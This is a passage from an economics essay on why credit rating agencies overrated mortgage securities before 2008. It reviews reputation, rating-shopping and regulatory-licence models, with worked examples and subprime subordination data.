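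But if all 20 issues default together or not at all, then once the agency has passed one bad issue, passing the other 19 brings in more fees without raising the chance of exposure. Passing them all now pays whenever p is below 1.3%, a threshold about twenty times as high as before.

Mortgage bonds were much closer to this second case. In the simplified CDO from the previous section, the senior claim lost money in 2% of cases, nearly always because of a national housing slump. An agency facing that probability for all 20 of its bad issues would refuse to pass them at the normal fee. If the fee tripled for a period, passing them would earn 60, the threshold would rise to 3.9%, and the agency would pass them all.

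Honest error and milking can therefore work together. If the true chance of a slump was 2% but the agency's analysts sincerely put it at 0.1%, passing the bad issues would seem profitable even at the normal fee. The agency would be knowingly careless about individual deals because it underestimated the chance of the one event that could expose it. In that case, there would be no proof that the agencies foresaw the crash, but this wouldn't mean that incentives played no part in it.

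### A second agency

The agencies in these models have no competitors, while Moody's, S&P and Fitch at least partly competed for the same business. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro add a second agency that rates different issues. If one agency loses investors' trust, the other becomes a monopolist and can charge more, so each has another reason to be accurate and outlast its rival. This incentive is weaker when the rival is also careful, because the rival is then less likely to fail. As a result, when one agency becomes more careful, the other becomes less so.

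Accuracy still falls in a boom that consists of higher fees, fewer defaults or more good issues. If the boom consists of a shortage of analysts, the effect on accuracy is uncertain, because accuracy costs each agency more but each also expects its rival to make more mistakes, which improves its own odds of becoming the only agency in the market.

Competition between two agencies can make ratings more or less accurate. A monopolist gains a bigger fee from carelessness but also has a more valuable business to lose. In the example, the monopolist's fee is 3 and each of two competitors is assumed to charge 1.5. When δ, which measures how much agencies care about the future, is 0.95, the monopolist catches 68% of bad issues and each competitor catches 58%. When δ is 0.9, the monopolist catches only 33% and each competitor 38%. So competition helps in this example only when the agencies care less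 about the future, and all of them are then much less accurate.

New entrants may not help much either. In Jeon and Lovo's model, an entrant must reach a certain reputation within a limited time to survive, and investors don't believe what it reports because it is in a hurry. A patient, established agency can wait for investors to judge it by its record.

### Do investors really leave?

The assumption that most needs testing is that investors abandon an agency permanently after a single default. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro chose it deliberately. Their model has many possible outcomes, depending on how investors respond to bad news, and permanent abandonment is the response that makes the agency most honest. Even under this assumption, they found that ratings become less accurate in booms.

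A milder punishment leaves the agency much more room to be lax. If investors in the one-issue illustration stay away for five periods and then come back, the agency loses about 3.4 instead of 15.2 when it is caught. Passing a bad issue is then profitable whenever p is below 29%. At a tripled fee, it is profitable whenever p is below 87%, so reputation hardly constrains the agency.

It would also be unreasonable for investors to desert an agency permanently after one default, because even an honest agency has some bad luck. Suppose each good issue has a 0.1% chance of defaulting. An honest agency that passes 80 good issues a period then has a 7.7% chance of at least one default each period, and would be out of business after about thirteen periods on average. Sensible investors therefore have to tolerate a few defaults, which means a lax agency can pass off some of its own as bad luck. The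 reputation cycles described earlier also require this tolerance.

Jeon and Lovo point out that the large agencies in fact remained very powerful after the crisis. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro partly answer this by suggesting that the loss of business in their model fits new kinds of security better than an agency's whole business. They note that the structured-finance market and its demand for ratings did dry up. They also mention harsher treatment by regulators as a possible punishment, and recall that the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed after its client Enron did.

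The collapse of the market for mortgage securities supports this case less than it seems to. Reputation gives an agency a reason to be careful only if careful agencies keep business that careless ones lose. When the whole market shuts down, even an agency that rated every deal correctly loses its fees. If the agencies expected lax ratings to end in such a collapse, each had reason to earn what it could beforehand, because its own good conduct would not have protected it. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro acknowledge that investors may stop trusting all agencies when one fails, but they don't make this their main case.

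The model also simplifies by assuming that the agency earns nothing for a bad rating. In practice, the agency collected an initial fee for its advice even if the issuer then went elsewhere, so it lost somewhat less by refusing a deal than it does in the model. The larger the part of the fee that an agency earns whatever rating it gives, the weaker its temptation to inflate ratings. Jeon and Lovo list a modest gap between the fees for high and low ratings among the conditions under which reputation can produce truthful ratings.

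Concern for reputation can also make ratings worse. In a model by Mariano that Jeon and Lovo describe, the agency wants investors to think it is well informed but isn't sure its own analysis is right. When everyone believes defaults are very unlikely, the agency ignores its private doubts and gives the rating most likely to prove correct. Such an agency would have gone along with the housing boom because it cared about its reputation. Its ratings would look much like those of an agency exploiting its reputation for profit, but higher fees alone wouldn't make them worse.

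An agency's reputation with issuers matters as well as its reputation with investors, because issuers choose which agency to hire. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, studies an agency that wants a double reputation, as strict among investors and lenient among issuers. Issuers know more about their own bonds than investors do, so they can tell when a rating is too generous, and a generous rating can bring them back with later deals. This reputation among issuers is worth far more when a few large issuers return with deal after deal, as they did in subprime mortgages, than when thousands of companies each borrow occasionally.

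## The case that trusting investors and rating shopping inflate ratings

Even if every agency rated honestly, the ratings that investors see could be too high, because issuers choose which ones to publish. When two agencies disagree about a bond, the issuer can buy the higher rating and not disclose the lower one. Economists call this rating shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, study a market in which no agency is biased, but the issuer sees several ratings, discloses only the most favourable and then auctions the asset.

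### The best of several honest opinions

A simple example, which isn't from their paper, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each agency's estimate of a bond's quality is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the higher of two estimates is too high by σ/√π, or 0.56σ, and the highest of three is too high by 0.85σ. If the issuer publishes the highest two of three and investors average them, the result is too high by 0.42σ on average.

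In a mortgage deal, each agency estimates the subordination needed for a AAA rating, and the issuer wants the lowest estimate. Suppose the correct figure for the billion-dollar pool in the first section is 15%. The table shows the average result when σ is 1 percentage point and when it is 4.

| What the issuer publishes | Average overstatement of quality | Subordination if σ is 1 point | Subordination if σ is 4 points |
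|---|---|---|---|
| One opinion, chosen in advance | 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| The better of two | 0.56σ | 14.4% | 12.7% |
| The best of three | 0.85σ | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| The best two of three, averaged | 0.42σ | 14.6% | 13.3% |

When the issuer picks the best of three opinions and the agencies make the larger errors, the AAA tranche is $884 million instead of $850 million, even though every agency is honest. Adding more honest agencies increases the inflation, since the best of five opinions is too high by 1.16σ on average. This weakens the case for fixing an industry of three dominant firms by letting in competitors.

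Publishing two ratings may protect investors better than the last row suggests. If both agencies must agree that a tranche is AAA, the stricter of the two decides its size. An issuer that drops the strictest of three agencies is then bound by the middle opinion, which is right on average. The issuer still gains, because the strictest agency would have required 0.85σ more protection on average, but shopping has only removed a margin of safety.

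### Why complexity matters

Issuers had been paying for ratings since around 1970, but the trouble took more than thirty years to appear, and a theory that blames shopping must account for the delay. In a column for CEPR, a European network of economists, Skreta and Veldkamp attribute it to securities becoming more complex. Agencies give nearly identical ratings to a simple bond, and the issuer publishes them all because more information makes investors less uncertain and willing to pay more. As bonds become harder to judge, the ratings differ more, and beyond some level of complexity the issuer earns more by hiding the worst ones. An issuer who plans to shop may even make the security more complicated to get a wider choice of ratings.

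The column points out that complex CDOs defaulted far more often than corporate bonds with the same ratings, and that mortgage securities were downgraded more widely than securities backed by simpler collateral. Most of S&P's AAA ratings outside housing survived, which fits this pattern. But the complex securities were also the most exposed to house prices, so an honest mistake about housing would have produced much the same results.

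Rating shopping works only when agencies make different mistakes. If two agencies' errors each have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the higher of the two ratings is too high by 0.56σ√(1 − ρ) on average. A correlation of 0.75 halves the effect compared with uncorrelated errors, and if both agencies make exactly the same mistake, the issuer gains nothing from shopping. The more the disaster came from a shared error about a national fall in house prices, the less shopping can explain it.

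Greater complexity doesn't necessarily make investors overpay by more, either. Suppose that the true quality of bonds has a standard deviation of 1, and that investors know ratings are noisy but don't know that issuers select them. These investors give a rating less weight when its noise, σ, is large. If issuers publish the better of two ratings, investors overvalue the average bond by 0.56σ/(1 + σ²), which is about 0.06 when σ is 0.1, 0.28 when σ is 1, and 0.06 again when σ is 10. Selection misleads them most when ratings are noisy enough to differ but still accurate enough to influence them. Investors who take every rating at face value don't discount noisy ratings, so their error keeps growing with σ.

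### When investors know about shopping

Rational investors who knew how many opinions an issuer had collected could correct for the selection. They might not need to, because if they knew an issuer was withholding a second rating, they would assume the worst, and an issuer whose second rating was merely mediocre would publish it to avoid that suspicion.

Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, analyse rating shopping when investors can't see an issuer's contacts with the agencies. An issuer with one published rating may have hidden a second or never asked for it. This uncertainty lets issuers disclose selectively even though every investor is rational. Investors allow for the bias in the prices they pay, but the ratings become a noisier guide to quality, and money goes to the wrong projects.

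Suppose that half of issuers consult one agency, while the other half consult two and publish the better rating. Published ratings are then too high by 0.28σ on average, and investors who can't tell the issuers apart might deduct 0.28σ from every rating. They would pay the right price on average, but they would overvalue shoppers' bonds by 0.28σ and undervalue the others by the same amount. An issuer who consulted only one agency can't prove it and suffers the deduction anyway, so it may as well shop too.

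Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2008, "There is a lot of rating shopping that goes on." He added that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired to rate it. Investors could therefore have known that shopping was common without knowing which bonds it affected. That would explain why they wasted money on particular bonds, but not why they overpaid for mortgage securities as a whole.

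### Fees, reputation and naive investors

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) explain the overpayment by assuming that some investors take ratings at face value. They call these investors "trusting", though other economists usually call them naive. The other investors are sophisticated and understand the agencies' and issuers' incentives. Agencies in this model can also lie, so it combines ratings shopping with the choice between fees and reputation from the previous section.

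An agency announces its fee F, studies the bond and shows the issuer a proposed rating. As in Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's model, only a good rating earns the fee, and only bad bonds default, with probability p. Half of all bonds are bad, and the agency's analysis is right with probability e. If the agency gives a good rating to a bond that its analysis says is bad, the bond defaults with probability ep. Investors then ignore its ratings, and it loses future business worth L. The agency therefore inflates the rating when

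F > epL.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, investors forgive an agency after a default if its analysis had wrongly indicated that the bond was good. This assumes that investors can by then tell a lie from an honest mistake, which Bolton and colleagues call a "somewhat extreme" simplification. The assumption makes lying riskier in the model than it may be in practice.

The fee depends on how many investors are naive, because only they pay more for a deal with an inflated rating. The following example uses invented numbers to make the model's comparison between the fee and the expected cost of lying. Suppose an issuer could make $2 million by selling an unrated deal to everyone, or $4 million by selling a top-rated deal if all investors were naive. If only a share α of investors is naive and the rest stay away, the issuer makes 4α million with the rating, so it will pay up to 4α − 2 million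 for it. If e is 90%, p is 2% and L is $50 million, lying costs the agency $900,000 on average. The fee can exceed that cost only if more than 72.5% of investors are naive.

In a boom, bad bonds default less often. If p falls to 1%, the expected cost of lying halves to $450,000, and only about 61% of investors need to be naive for lying to be profitable. Bolton and colleagues also expect more investors to be naive in a boom, because checking seems less worthwhile when most bonds are good. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro predicted worse ratings in booms without assuming that any investors are naive, so a fall in rating quality between 2004 and 2007 would fit both theories.

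Better analysis doesn't reliably reduce ratings inflation. Naive investors pay more for ratings from an agency they know to be accurate, which makes a false rating more valuable. But when an accurate agency ignores its own bad findings, the bond is also more likely to default.

### How a second honest agency can do harm

Suppose two agencies rate honestly and each is right 90% of the time. They disagree about 18% of bonds, and those bonds are as likely to be bad as good. The issuer publishes only the good rating, and a naive investor who sees it thinks the bond has a 90% chance of being good. Using two agencies instead of one raises the share of bad bonds that get at least one good rating from 10% to 19%.

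Sophisticated investors understand what a missing rating means, but they don't buy, because the issuer does better by charging the high price that naive investors will pay. Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two honest agencies always produce a smaller total gain for issuers, agencies and investors than one honest agency does, even though a second opinion should make everyone better informed. Two lying agencies do no better than one lying agency, and either is worse than having no ratings.

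This case for monopoly is weaker than it sounds. The model assumes a minimum share of naive investors, because issuers would have no reason to shop if all investors were sophisticated. The proof also compares one agency with two that behave the same way, but two honest agencies do better than one dishonest one. Competition might make agencies more honest, since an agency with a rival can charge only for what its rating adds to the other's and so earns less by lying. But competition also reduces the value of the future business that lying puts at risk. In a simple two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out, and with or without competition, agencies are honest in the first period only if they care more about the second.

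The evidence on whether competition inflates ratings is mixed. Becker and Milbourn, whose work Bolton and colleagues cite, found that corporate bond ratings rose as Fitch gained market share. Shopping is an unlikely reason, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every corporate bond. The agencies seem more likely to have loosened their standards to compete. But Jeon and Lovo mention that when S&P began rating insurance companies, until then a monopoly of A. M. Best, it applied stricter standards than the incumbent.

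### Redesigning the bond to get the rating

An issuer who dislikes a rating can also change the deal, which Bolton and colleagues treat as another form of shopping. The issuer adds just enough protection to the senior tranche for it to qualify for a good rating.

A rating scale can mislead investors even if the agency applies it correctly. Suppose a AAA rating covers bonds with a default risk between zero and 0.1%. Investors used to companies spread evenly across that range would expect an average risk of 0.05%. If issuers design every tranche to have a risk of 0.1%, the true average is twice what those investors expect. Pagano and Volpin (2010), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, argue that coarse rating scales encourage this because each grade covers a wider range of risk.

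Bolton and colleagues assume in this part of the paper that every investor is naive and that dividing up risk has no value of its own. Under those assumptions, all this restructuring is pure waste and serves only to deceive investors. That conclusion is too strong for real mortgage securities, because a pension fund might reasonably want a safer claim on a pool of mortgages while a hedge fund wants a riskier one.

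### Why honest raters are not enough

In the models of Mathis and colleagues and of Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, ratings become unreliable when an agency stops being honest or careful, and having enough future business to lose can prevent this. Issuers can shop for ratings even when every agency is honest and careful, so a stronger concern for reputation doesn't eliminate shopping.

Rating shopping can even cause an honest agency to lose business when it tries to protect its record. Its published ratings will look too generous on average, because issuers publish them mostly when its errors happen to be favourable. Suppose the agency responds by making all its ratings stricter by σ, the standard deviation of its errors. If it competes with one equally accurate agency, its rating will be the more favourable one only about 24% of the time, down from 50%. If issuers publish only the more favourable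 rating, the agency will have about half as many ratings published as before.

In 2008 the New York attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three agencies under which issuers would pay for the initial analysis upfront. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, an upfront fee that doesn't depend on the result removes an agency's reason to lie, but issuers can still hide ratings. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating that an issuer paid for. In their model, the two rules together give the best result possible with the information the agencies have. But an agency already paid in full has less reason to do careful work, so they suggest that regulators oversee its methods.

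Pagano and Volpin doubt that disclosing hidden ratings would be enough to prevent rating shopping. An issuer that can study the agencies' models can predict which agency will be most lenient and hire only that one, so there would be no hidden rating to disclose.

An issuer of mortgage bonds had some freedom to choose among the agencies. In an earlier draft of *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) note that a corporate bond with two ratings always had them from Moody's and S&P, while any two of the three agencies might rate a subprime deal. The share of subprime deals with only two ratings rose substantially after 2005. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro don't treat this as proof of shopping, and a missing third rating could also reflect an issuer's wish to save a fee. If issuers did shop, deals with fewer ratings should turn out worse, because an issuer whose deal had published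 ratings from all three agencies had none to hide. Later researchers checked whether this was so.

The draft also cites a CFA Institute survey that casts doubt on the assumption that agencies were honest. Of the 1,940 finance professionals who responded, 11% said they had seen an agency change a rating under outside pressure. The figure doesn't show how often this happened, but rating shopping and dishonest ratings could easily have occurred together.

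### Are investors really naive?

Some investors may have found the analysis too hard. Pagano and Volpin examine the prospectus for GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, the New Century deal described earlier. The prospectus has 555 pages, about 20 of which contain statistics on the loans. An investor faced with such documents could reasonably decide to rely on the agencies. But investors do not need to understand mortgages to correct for shopping. They only have to realise that issuers choose which ratings to show them, and employers face the same problem when they read a job applicant's references.

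Lloyd Blankfein, the head of Goldman Sachs, wrote in 2009 that too many institutions had left their risk analysis to the agencies. But Goldman had arranged mortgage securities, including the New Century deal, so it had an interest in blaming its customers' judgement.

*Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* provides evidence that corporate bond investors are not naive about ratings. It finds that agencies biased in a company's favour are more likely to rate its new bonds, especially when a bond has only one rating, and that issuers often delay less favourable ratings until after the sale. The effects are strongest for complex bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp would expect. Bonds with inflated ratings are more likely to default, but investors allow for the bias, which suggests they can detect at least some shopping. Buyers of AAA mortgage securities may have been less careful, so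 the prices of those securities need a separate test.

An investor can also behave naively without being fooled. Bolton and colleagues suggest that a pension fund manager whose pay barely depends on how the bonds perform has little reason to question a rating. Pagano and Volpin also point to managers whose pay rewards them for taking risks even when the return is too low. Such a manager may knowingly buy an overrated bond for the extra yield, as the banks do in Cole and Cooley's account.

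Financial rules can have the same effect. If a fund may hold only AAA securities and these are scarce, it will pay extra for them whether or not it trusts the rating. Jeon and Lovo consider such rules the most sensible justification for assuming that naive investors exist. This changes the explanation considerably, since publishing every hidden rating would help investors who had been misled but do little for a fund that bought the bond to meet its AAA requirement.

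## The case that reputation was never the constraint

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argued that the agencies' real business had become helping issuers and investors satisfy financial rules, which doesn't require anyone to trust the ratings. Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, doubted that reputation can discipline an agency when it rates a new kind of security, because an agency with no track record in a product has no reputation there to lose. If either is right, reputation never did much to keep mortgage ratings honest.

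### Selling compliance

Partnoy sought to explain why the agencies prospered even though they failed to anticipate a string of defaults and crises in the 1990s, from Orange County in California to several governments in Latin America and Southeast Asia. He suspected that ratings matched defaults as well as they did partly because agencies corrected them after the bad news was out. He argued that the agencies prospered because they sell "regulatory licences". A good rating lets the issuer and its investors avoid costs that financial rules would otherwise impose, so it is worth paying for whether or not it is accurate.

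He illustrates this with a company called Upton that grades meat. At first, shoppers pay for Upton's grades only while the grades are accurate. Then the Department of Agriculture decides that people may buy only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved companies may award the grade. Upton can now charge more, because it has few rivals. It can also give Grade A to meat padded with fat and filler. Shoppers may stop believing the grade, but they still can't buy meat without it. Upton's reputation with shoppers hardly matters as long as the department keeps the company on the approved list.

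The history of bond ratings fits this story fairly well. In 1931, soon after the Great Crash had discredited many ratings, the regulator of national banks told those banks to write down bonds rated below BBB. Its stricter ruling of 1936 put more than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bonds off limits. Missouri's bankers complained that nothing in the agencies' record justified such power, but ratings became more widely used than ever. According to Partnoy, the importance of ratings then grew little until the 1970s, when regulators began writing them into hundreds of new rules. But the bond market was also becoming larger and more complicated, so the timing alone doesn't prove that regulation made the agencies rich.

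Hunt also points out that the agencies publish much of their rating methodology for free, which would be odd if customers were paying for good analysis. But publishing it helps arrangers design deals that will get the rating they want, so the agencies had a commercial reason to do it whether or not customers were paying for analysis.

### When rules make analysis unprofitable

In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) find that if the regulatory reward is large enough, an agency does better to stop gathering information, inflate ratings and help investors get around the rules, even if nobody is naive.

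An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose half of all issues are good and create $2 of value per $100 of bonds, while the other half are bad and destroy $3. Analysis costs 50 cents per issue and always tells them apart. Because of the rules, investors will pay an extra y dollars per $100 of top-rated bonds. A single agency collects all the gains through its fees.

If the agency analyses every issue and passes only the good ones, it makes an average per issue of 0.5 × (2 + y) − 0.5. If it skips the analysis and passes everything, it makes 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 + y.

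| Regulatory reward per $100 of bonds (y) | Average profit from careful rating | Average profit from passing everything |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| $1 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| $2 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| $3 | $2.00 | $2.50 |

Above $2, careful analysis no longer pays. Turning down a bad issue avoids a $3 loss, but it also gives up the regulatory reward. In general, the agency stops analysing when

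y > b − c/s,

where b is the loss on a bad issue, c the cost of analysing an issue and s the share of issues that are bad. Analysis is therefore more likely to stop when securities are expensive to analyse, or when the bad ones are only slightly worse than they should be. Mortgage tranches could easily meet both conditions, since they were complicated and a lax rating might mean only a slightly oversized AAA class.

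A small reward can have the opposite effect, and Opp and colleagues find that such rules may make ratings more or less informative. If analysis costs $1.10 in the example, an agency can't make money without the rules. A reward of 50 cents makes careful rating profitable, but a reward of $1 is so generous that the agency earns more by passing everything.

Investors in this example know that an inflated rating carries no information, and they pay a price that allows for it. The agency hasn't deceived them, so they have no reason to punish it. The assumption that investors know this is also the main difficulty in applying the theory to 2007. If buyers had known that AAA ratings on mortgage bonds were uninformative, the downgrades should not have shocked them. Perhaps the managers who bought the bonds understood the risk and their shareholders or clients didn't, but the theory then depends on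 someone being misinformed after all.

### What a change in the rules did to bond prices

In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, Kisgen and Strahan (2010) separate a rating's regulatory value from its information. They use the SEC's recognition of a fourth agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), in February 2003. DBRS had already been rating companies, and recognition didn't make its analysts better informed, but it let investors use DBRS ratings to satisfy regulatory requirements.

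Yields moved in the direction the DBRS ratings implied. A company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points for each notch by which DBRS rated it above the other recognised agencies. On a $200 million bond, that would save $780,000 a year, roughly eight to ten times the usual one-off fee for rating it.

Regulation explains the effect of DBRS's recognition better than the idea that investors took it as a sign DBRS was good at its job. The SEC itself worried in 2008 that its label might look like an endorsement. If investors had read it that way, DBRS's harsher ratings should have mattered as much as its generous ones, but Kisgen and Strahan found that the effect came from the generous ones. It was also larger near the border between investment grade and junk, where many of the rules apply.

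The study shows that issuers had good reason to pay for a rating's legal effect, but not that any agency lowered its standards to sell ratings. *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage* (Stanton and Wallace, 2018) addresses that question more directly. It examines commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are bonds backed by loans on property such as offices and shops. In 2002 American regulators cut the risk weight on CMBS rated AAA or AA from 100% to 20%. At the standard 8% capital requirement, a bank holding $100 of these bonds now needed $1.60 of capital instead of $8.

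Yields on AAA and AA CMBS then fell relative to corporate bonds. Lower-rated CMBS, which got no such relief, showed no comparable drop. Lower-rated CMBS also moved up to AA or AAA faster than similar residential mortgage bonds. In a 2010 version of the study, Stanton and Wallace reported that the underlying loans had changed little between 1996 and 2008, but that agencies had let subordination fall until it gave supposedly safe tranches too little protection.

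One would expect thinner protection for much the same loans if agencies were selling access to lower capital requirements. But the thinner protection could also mean that agencies had been too strict with early CMBS deals and relaxed as the loans performed well. The evidence from yields that buyers valued the capital relief is stronger than the evidence from ratings that agencies lowered their standards to provide it.

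The regulatory licence also doesn't easily explain why ratings failed on mortgage securities in particular. The rules also rewarded AAA ratings on corporate bonds and on securities backed by other loans, and most of S&P's AAA ratings on those other securities survived the crisis. Regulation may explain why agencies could sell poor ratings, but not why they sold so many on mortgage securities. The formula above suggests that mortgages were harder to analyse or that agencies expected each bad rating to do them less harm. Arrangers could also design mortgage tranches to collect the regulatory reward, which an industrial company can't easily do with its own credit.

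Partnoy wanted regulators to remove ratings from their rules and instead use credit spreads, the extra yield investors demand for bearing a bond's risk. Hunt thinks relying on ratings may still be the least bad option, because market prices can disappear in a panic and also reflect things other than credit risk. Regulators would struggle to produce ratings themselves, since S&P alone maintained around 1.25 million.

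### No record to lose

Hunt's own argument doesn't depend on regulation or on issuers paying for ratings. In his model, rational investors buy ratings directly from the agency. The agency knows whether it can rate a new product well, but investors don't.

Suppose a good rating is worth $1,000 to an investor, while a bad one is worth −$500 because it leads to worse investments than the investor would have made alone. If investors think there is a 75% chance that the agency knows what it is doing, a rating is worth

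0.75 × $1,000 − 0.25 × $500 = $625.

They will pay up to that amount, knowing that the rating may be bad. They will pay something as long as they believe the agency has more than a one-in-three chance of being competent.

Now suppose the agency knows that it can't rate the product well. It can sell ratings for up to $625 until investors find out, or it can refuse and earn nothing. Once investors find out, a competent agency can charge up to $1,000 and an incompetent one may earn nothing. A good reputation is therefore valuable, as it should be, but the incompetent agency still does better by selling bad ratings for a while than by never selling any. More competition doesn't change this choice, and neither does publishing better data on how past ratings performed.

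The agency might instead wait until it has learned to rate the product properly. Hunt thinks this will rarely be profitable. The market for a new security may never develop without ratings, and an agency may need to rate some deals in order to learn. Rivals can also build a reputation in the meantime. Even without these problems, money earned later is worth less. At a cost of capital of 11% to 12%, close to Moody's at the time, he estimates that a steady income for about the next seven years is worth as much today as the same annual income forever after that.

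Hunt's argument fits CDOs made from subprime bonds better than the bonds themselves. Tranched mortgage securities had existed since the 1980s, so the agencies had long experience with the basic structure, and S&P described its newer products as variations on older ones. But securities backed by subprime loans became important only in the 2000s. Hunt would say that the agencies' record of rating securities backed by safer borrowers' loans told investors little about how well they could rate subprime ones.

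The assumption that the agency knows it is incompetent also matters. If analysts sincerely believed that they could rate subprime deals, fear for the agency's reputation would not have stopped them. It might still have given them a reason to check their models more carefully, a choice that Hunt's simple model leaves out.

### One brand and one scale

Hunt doubts that issuing poor-quality ratings for one product would damage an agency's other business, a risk that might otherwise lead it to refuse to rate the product. Moody's had been rating Johnson & Johnson's bonds for nearly a century, and an investor who trusted that record had little reason to stop trusting it after Moody's misjudged subprime CDOs. In the second quarter of 2008, Moody's structured-finance revenue was 56% lower than a year earlier, while its revenue from rating investment-grade bonds rose.

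The best reply is that the agencies sold the new ratings under the same name and on the same scale as the old ones. When the SEC proposed a separate symbol for structured products in 2008, S&P and Fitch opposed it. Investors in Hunt's example need some reason to think that an agency has a 75% chance of rating a new product well, and its record in corporate bonds is an obvious one. If investors trust the new ratings because of that record, bad ratings on new products could also damage their trust in the agency's corporate ratings.

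Hunt accepts that trust can spread from old products to new ones, but doubts that distrust spreads back. That probably depends on why investors think the agency failed. An agency can be bad at modelling mortgages and still be good at analysing drug companies, so investors who blamed incompetence may have kept trusting its corporate ratings. But if they believed that it had knowingly sold bad mortgage ratings, they should have questioned its corporate ratings too, since it collects fees from both kinds of issuer.

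The revenue figures don't show whether companies kept paying Moody's because investors still trusted its corporate ratings, as Hunt thinks, or because the rules still required ratings, as Partnoy would say. The figures also predate the failure of Lehman Brothers, and much of the damage came later.

Hunt adds that the prospect of some damage to its corporate business might not have deterred an agency. Moody's structured-finance revenue rose from $172 million in 1999 to $891 million in 2007. By 2006 it made up 54% of the company's ratings revenue and had supplied two-thirds of the growth in that revenue since 2003. An agency might reasonably risk some of its older business for a new one of that size. His argument is close to the model of Mathis and colleagues, in which an agency stays honest only if enough of its income comes from other business.

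### "Disclose or disgorge"

Hunt proposes that an agency should give up its profits from rating a new type of product if the ratings turn out to fall below a set standard, unless it disclosed at the outset that they were of low quality. Nobody would have to prove that the agency had intended to deceive. In his example, the incompetent agency would surrender its $625, so it would gain nothing by hiding its incompetence. If regulators caught bad ratings only half the time, they would need to demand twice the profit to have the same effect.

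Bad ratings are hard to tell from bad luck. A single housing slump can ruin a whole class of securities, including some that an agency had rated as well as anyone could. Hunt replies that reputation has the same problem, because investors can't punish bad ratings unless they can recognise them. That is a fair answer to anyone who trusts reputation to discipline agencies, but a regulator would still have to choose a standard, and a harsh one could discourage competent agencies from rating new products.

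The proposal would also work badly if Partnoy is right, because an agency could disclose that its ratings were poor, keep its profits and go on selling the ratings to investors who needed a AAA rating to satisfy the rules.

### What should happen after a disaster

If an agency stays in business because investors trust it, it should lose customers well beyond the market where it failed after a disaster on the scale of 2008. Partnoy predicts that approved agencies will keep their customers, even if nobody respects them, as long as the rules reward their ratings. Jeon and Lovo think the large agencies' continued power after the crisis lends support to Partnoy's view, though they also see some truth in the reputation view. If Partnoy is right, demand for ratings of mortgage bonds should also recover once issuance resumes, since the licence is as useful as before. The agencies' fees should fall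 if regulators remove ratings from the rules.

If Hunt is right, the older corporate ratings business should survive even if the rules change, because investors still trust it. The agencies should struggle to sell ratings of the products they misjudged unless they can show that they have learned to rate them. But when another new security appears, investors should be willing to rely on the same agencies again, provided that new-product ratings have been useful on average.

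Removing ratings from official rules would not be a clean test between the two, because many private investment guidelines and loan contracts also require ratings, and often name Moody's and S&P. These private requirements could support the agencies' fees long after the official ones had gone, so steady revenue would not prove that investors still trusted the ratings. A sharp fall in fees would be much more informative, because Hunt's argument gives no reason to expect one.

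## Whether standards for mortgage securities fell between 2004 and 2007

If the agencies were knowingly sacrificing their reputation, their ratings should have become more generous as the mortgage boom grew. An agency that was honestly mistaken about house prices could have applied the same standard every year and been wrong every time. Ashcraft and colleagues tried to measure whether the standard changed.

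The study covers 3,144 subprime and Alt-A deals, nearly 90% of those issued from 2001 to 2007. The deals contained 59,955 securities, backed by about 12.1 million loans. The data include each security's first rating and details of each loan, such as the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and whether the borrower later stopped paying. The study excludes deals containing loans whose balance could grow over time, most of which belonged to the Alt-A market.

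### The cushions stopped growing before the loans stopped getting worse

The unadjusted figures show no fall in standards. This table gives yearly averages for subprime deals.

| Year of issue | Deals | Subordination below AAA | Loans with low or no documentation | Local house price growth over the previous year | Deals with bond insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 63 | 9.9% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 39.7% |
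| 2002 | 90 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 8.3% | 35.6% |
| 2003 | 166 | 13.9% | 33.6% | 8.8% | 18.7% |
| 2004 | 286 | 16.5% | 36.8% | 15.6% | 19.2% |
| 2005 | 370 | 19.5% | 42.4% | 17.7% | 9.2% |
| 2006 | 422 | 19.6% | 46.0% | 12.5% | 5.9% |
| 2007 | 210 | 19.7% | 45.1% | 3.0% | 11.4% |

AAA bonds from 2007 had about twice as much protection below them as AAA bonds from 2001. Kanef's claim that Moody's raised its protection levels by about 30% between 2003 and 2006 is believable, because average subordination in the table rose by 41% over the same years. Some of that increase replaced insurance, as insured deals became much rarer. Insured deals need less subordination because an outside company promises to cover losses on some of the bonds.

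Measured quarterly, subprime subordination rose until the end of 2004, stayed roughly flat until mid-2007, and rose sharply in the second half of 2007, after the crisis had begun. Alt-A deals followed a similar but weaker pattern, with average subordination of 6.3% in 2001, 7.4% in 2005 and 7.1% in 2007.

The loans kept changing after the cushions stopped growing. Between 2004 and 2006, the share of low-documentation loans in subprime deals rose by nine percentage points, and second mortgages went from about 3% of the average deal to nearly 10%. The average borrower also owed slightly more relative to the value of the house. But the average credit score rose a little, from 623 to 630, so an analyst who relied heavily on scores might have thought that borrowers were getting safer. Judging whether a cushion of 19% or 20% was still large enough requires combining all these changes into a single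 measure of risk.

### Adjusting for the risk that agencies could see

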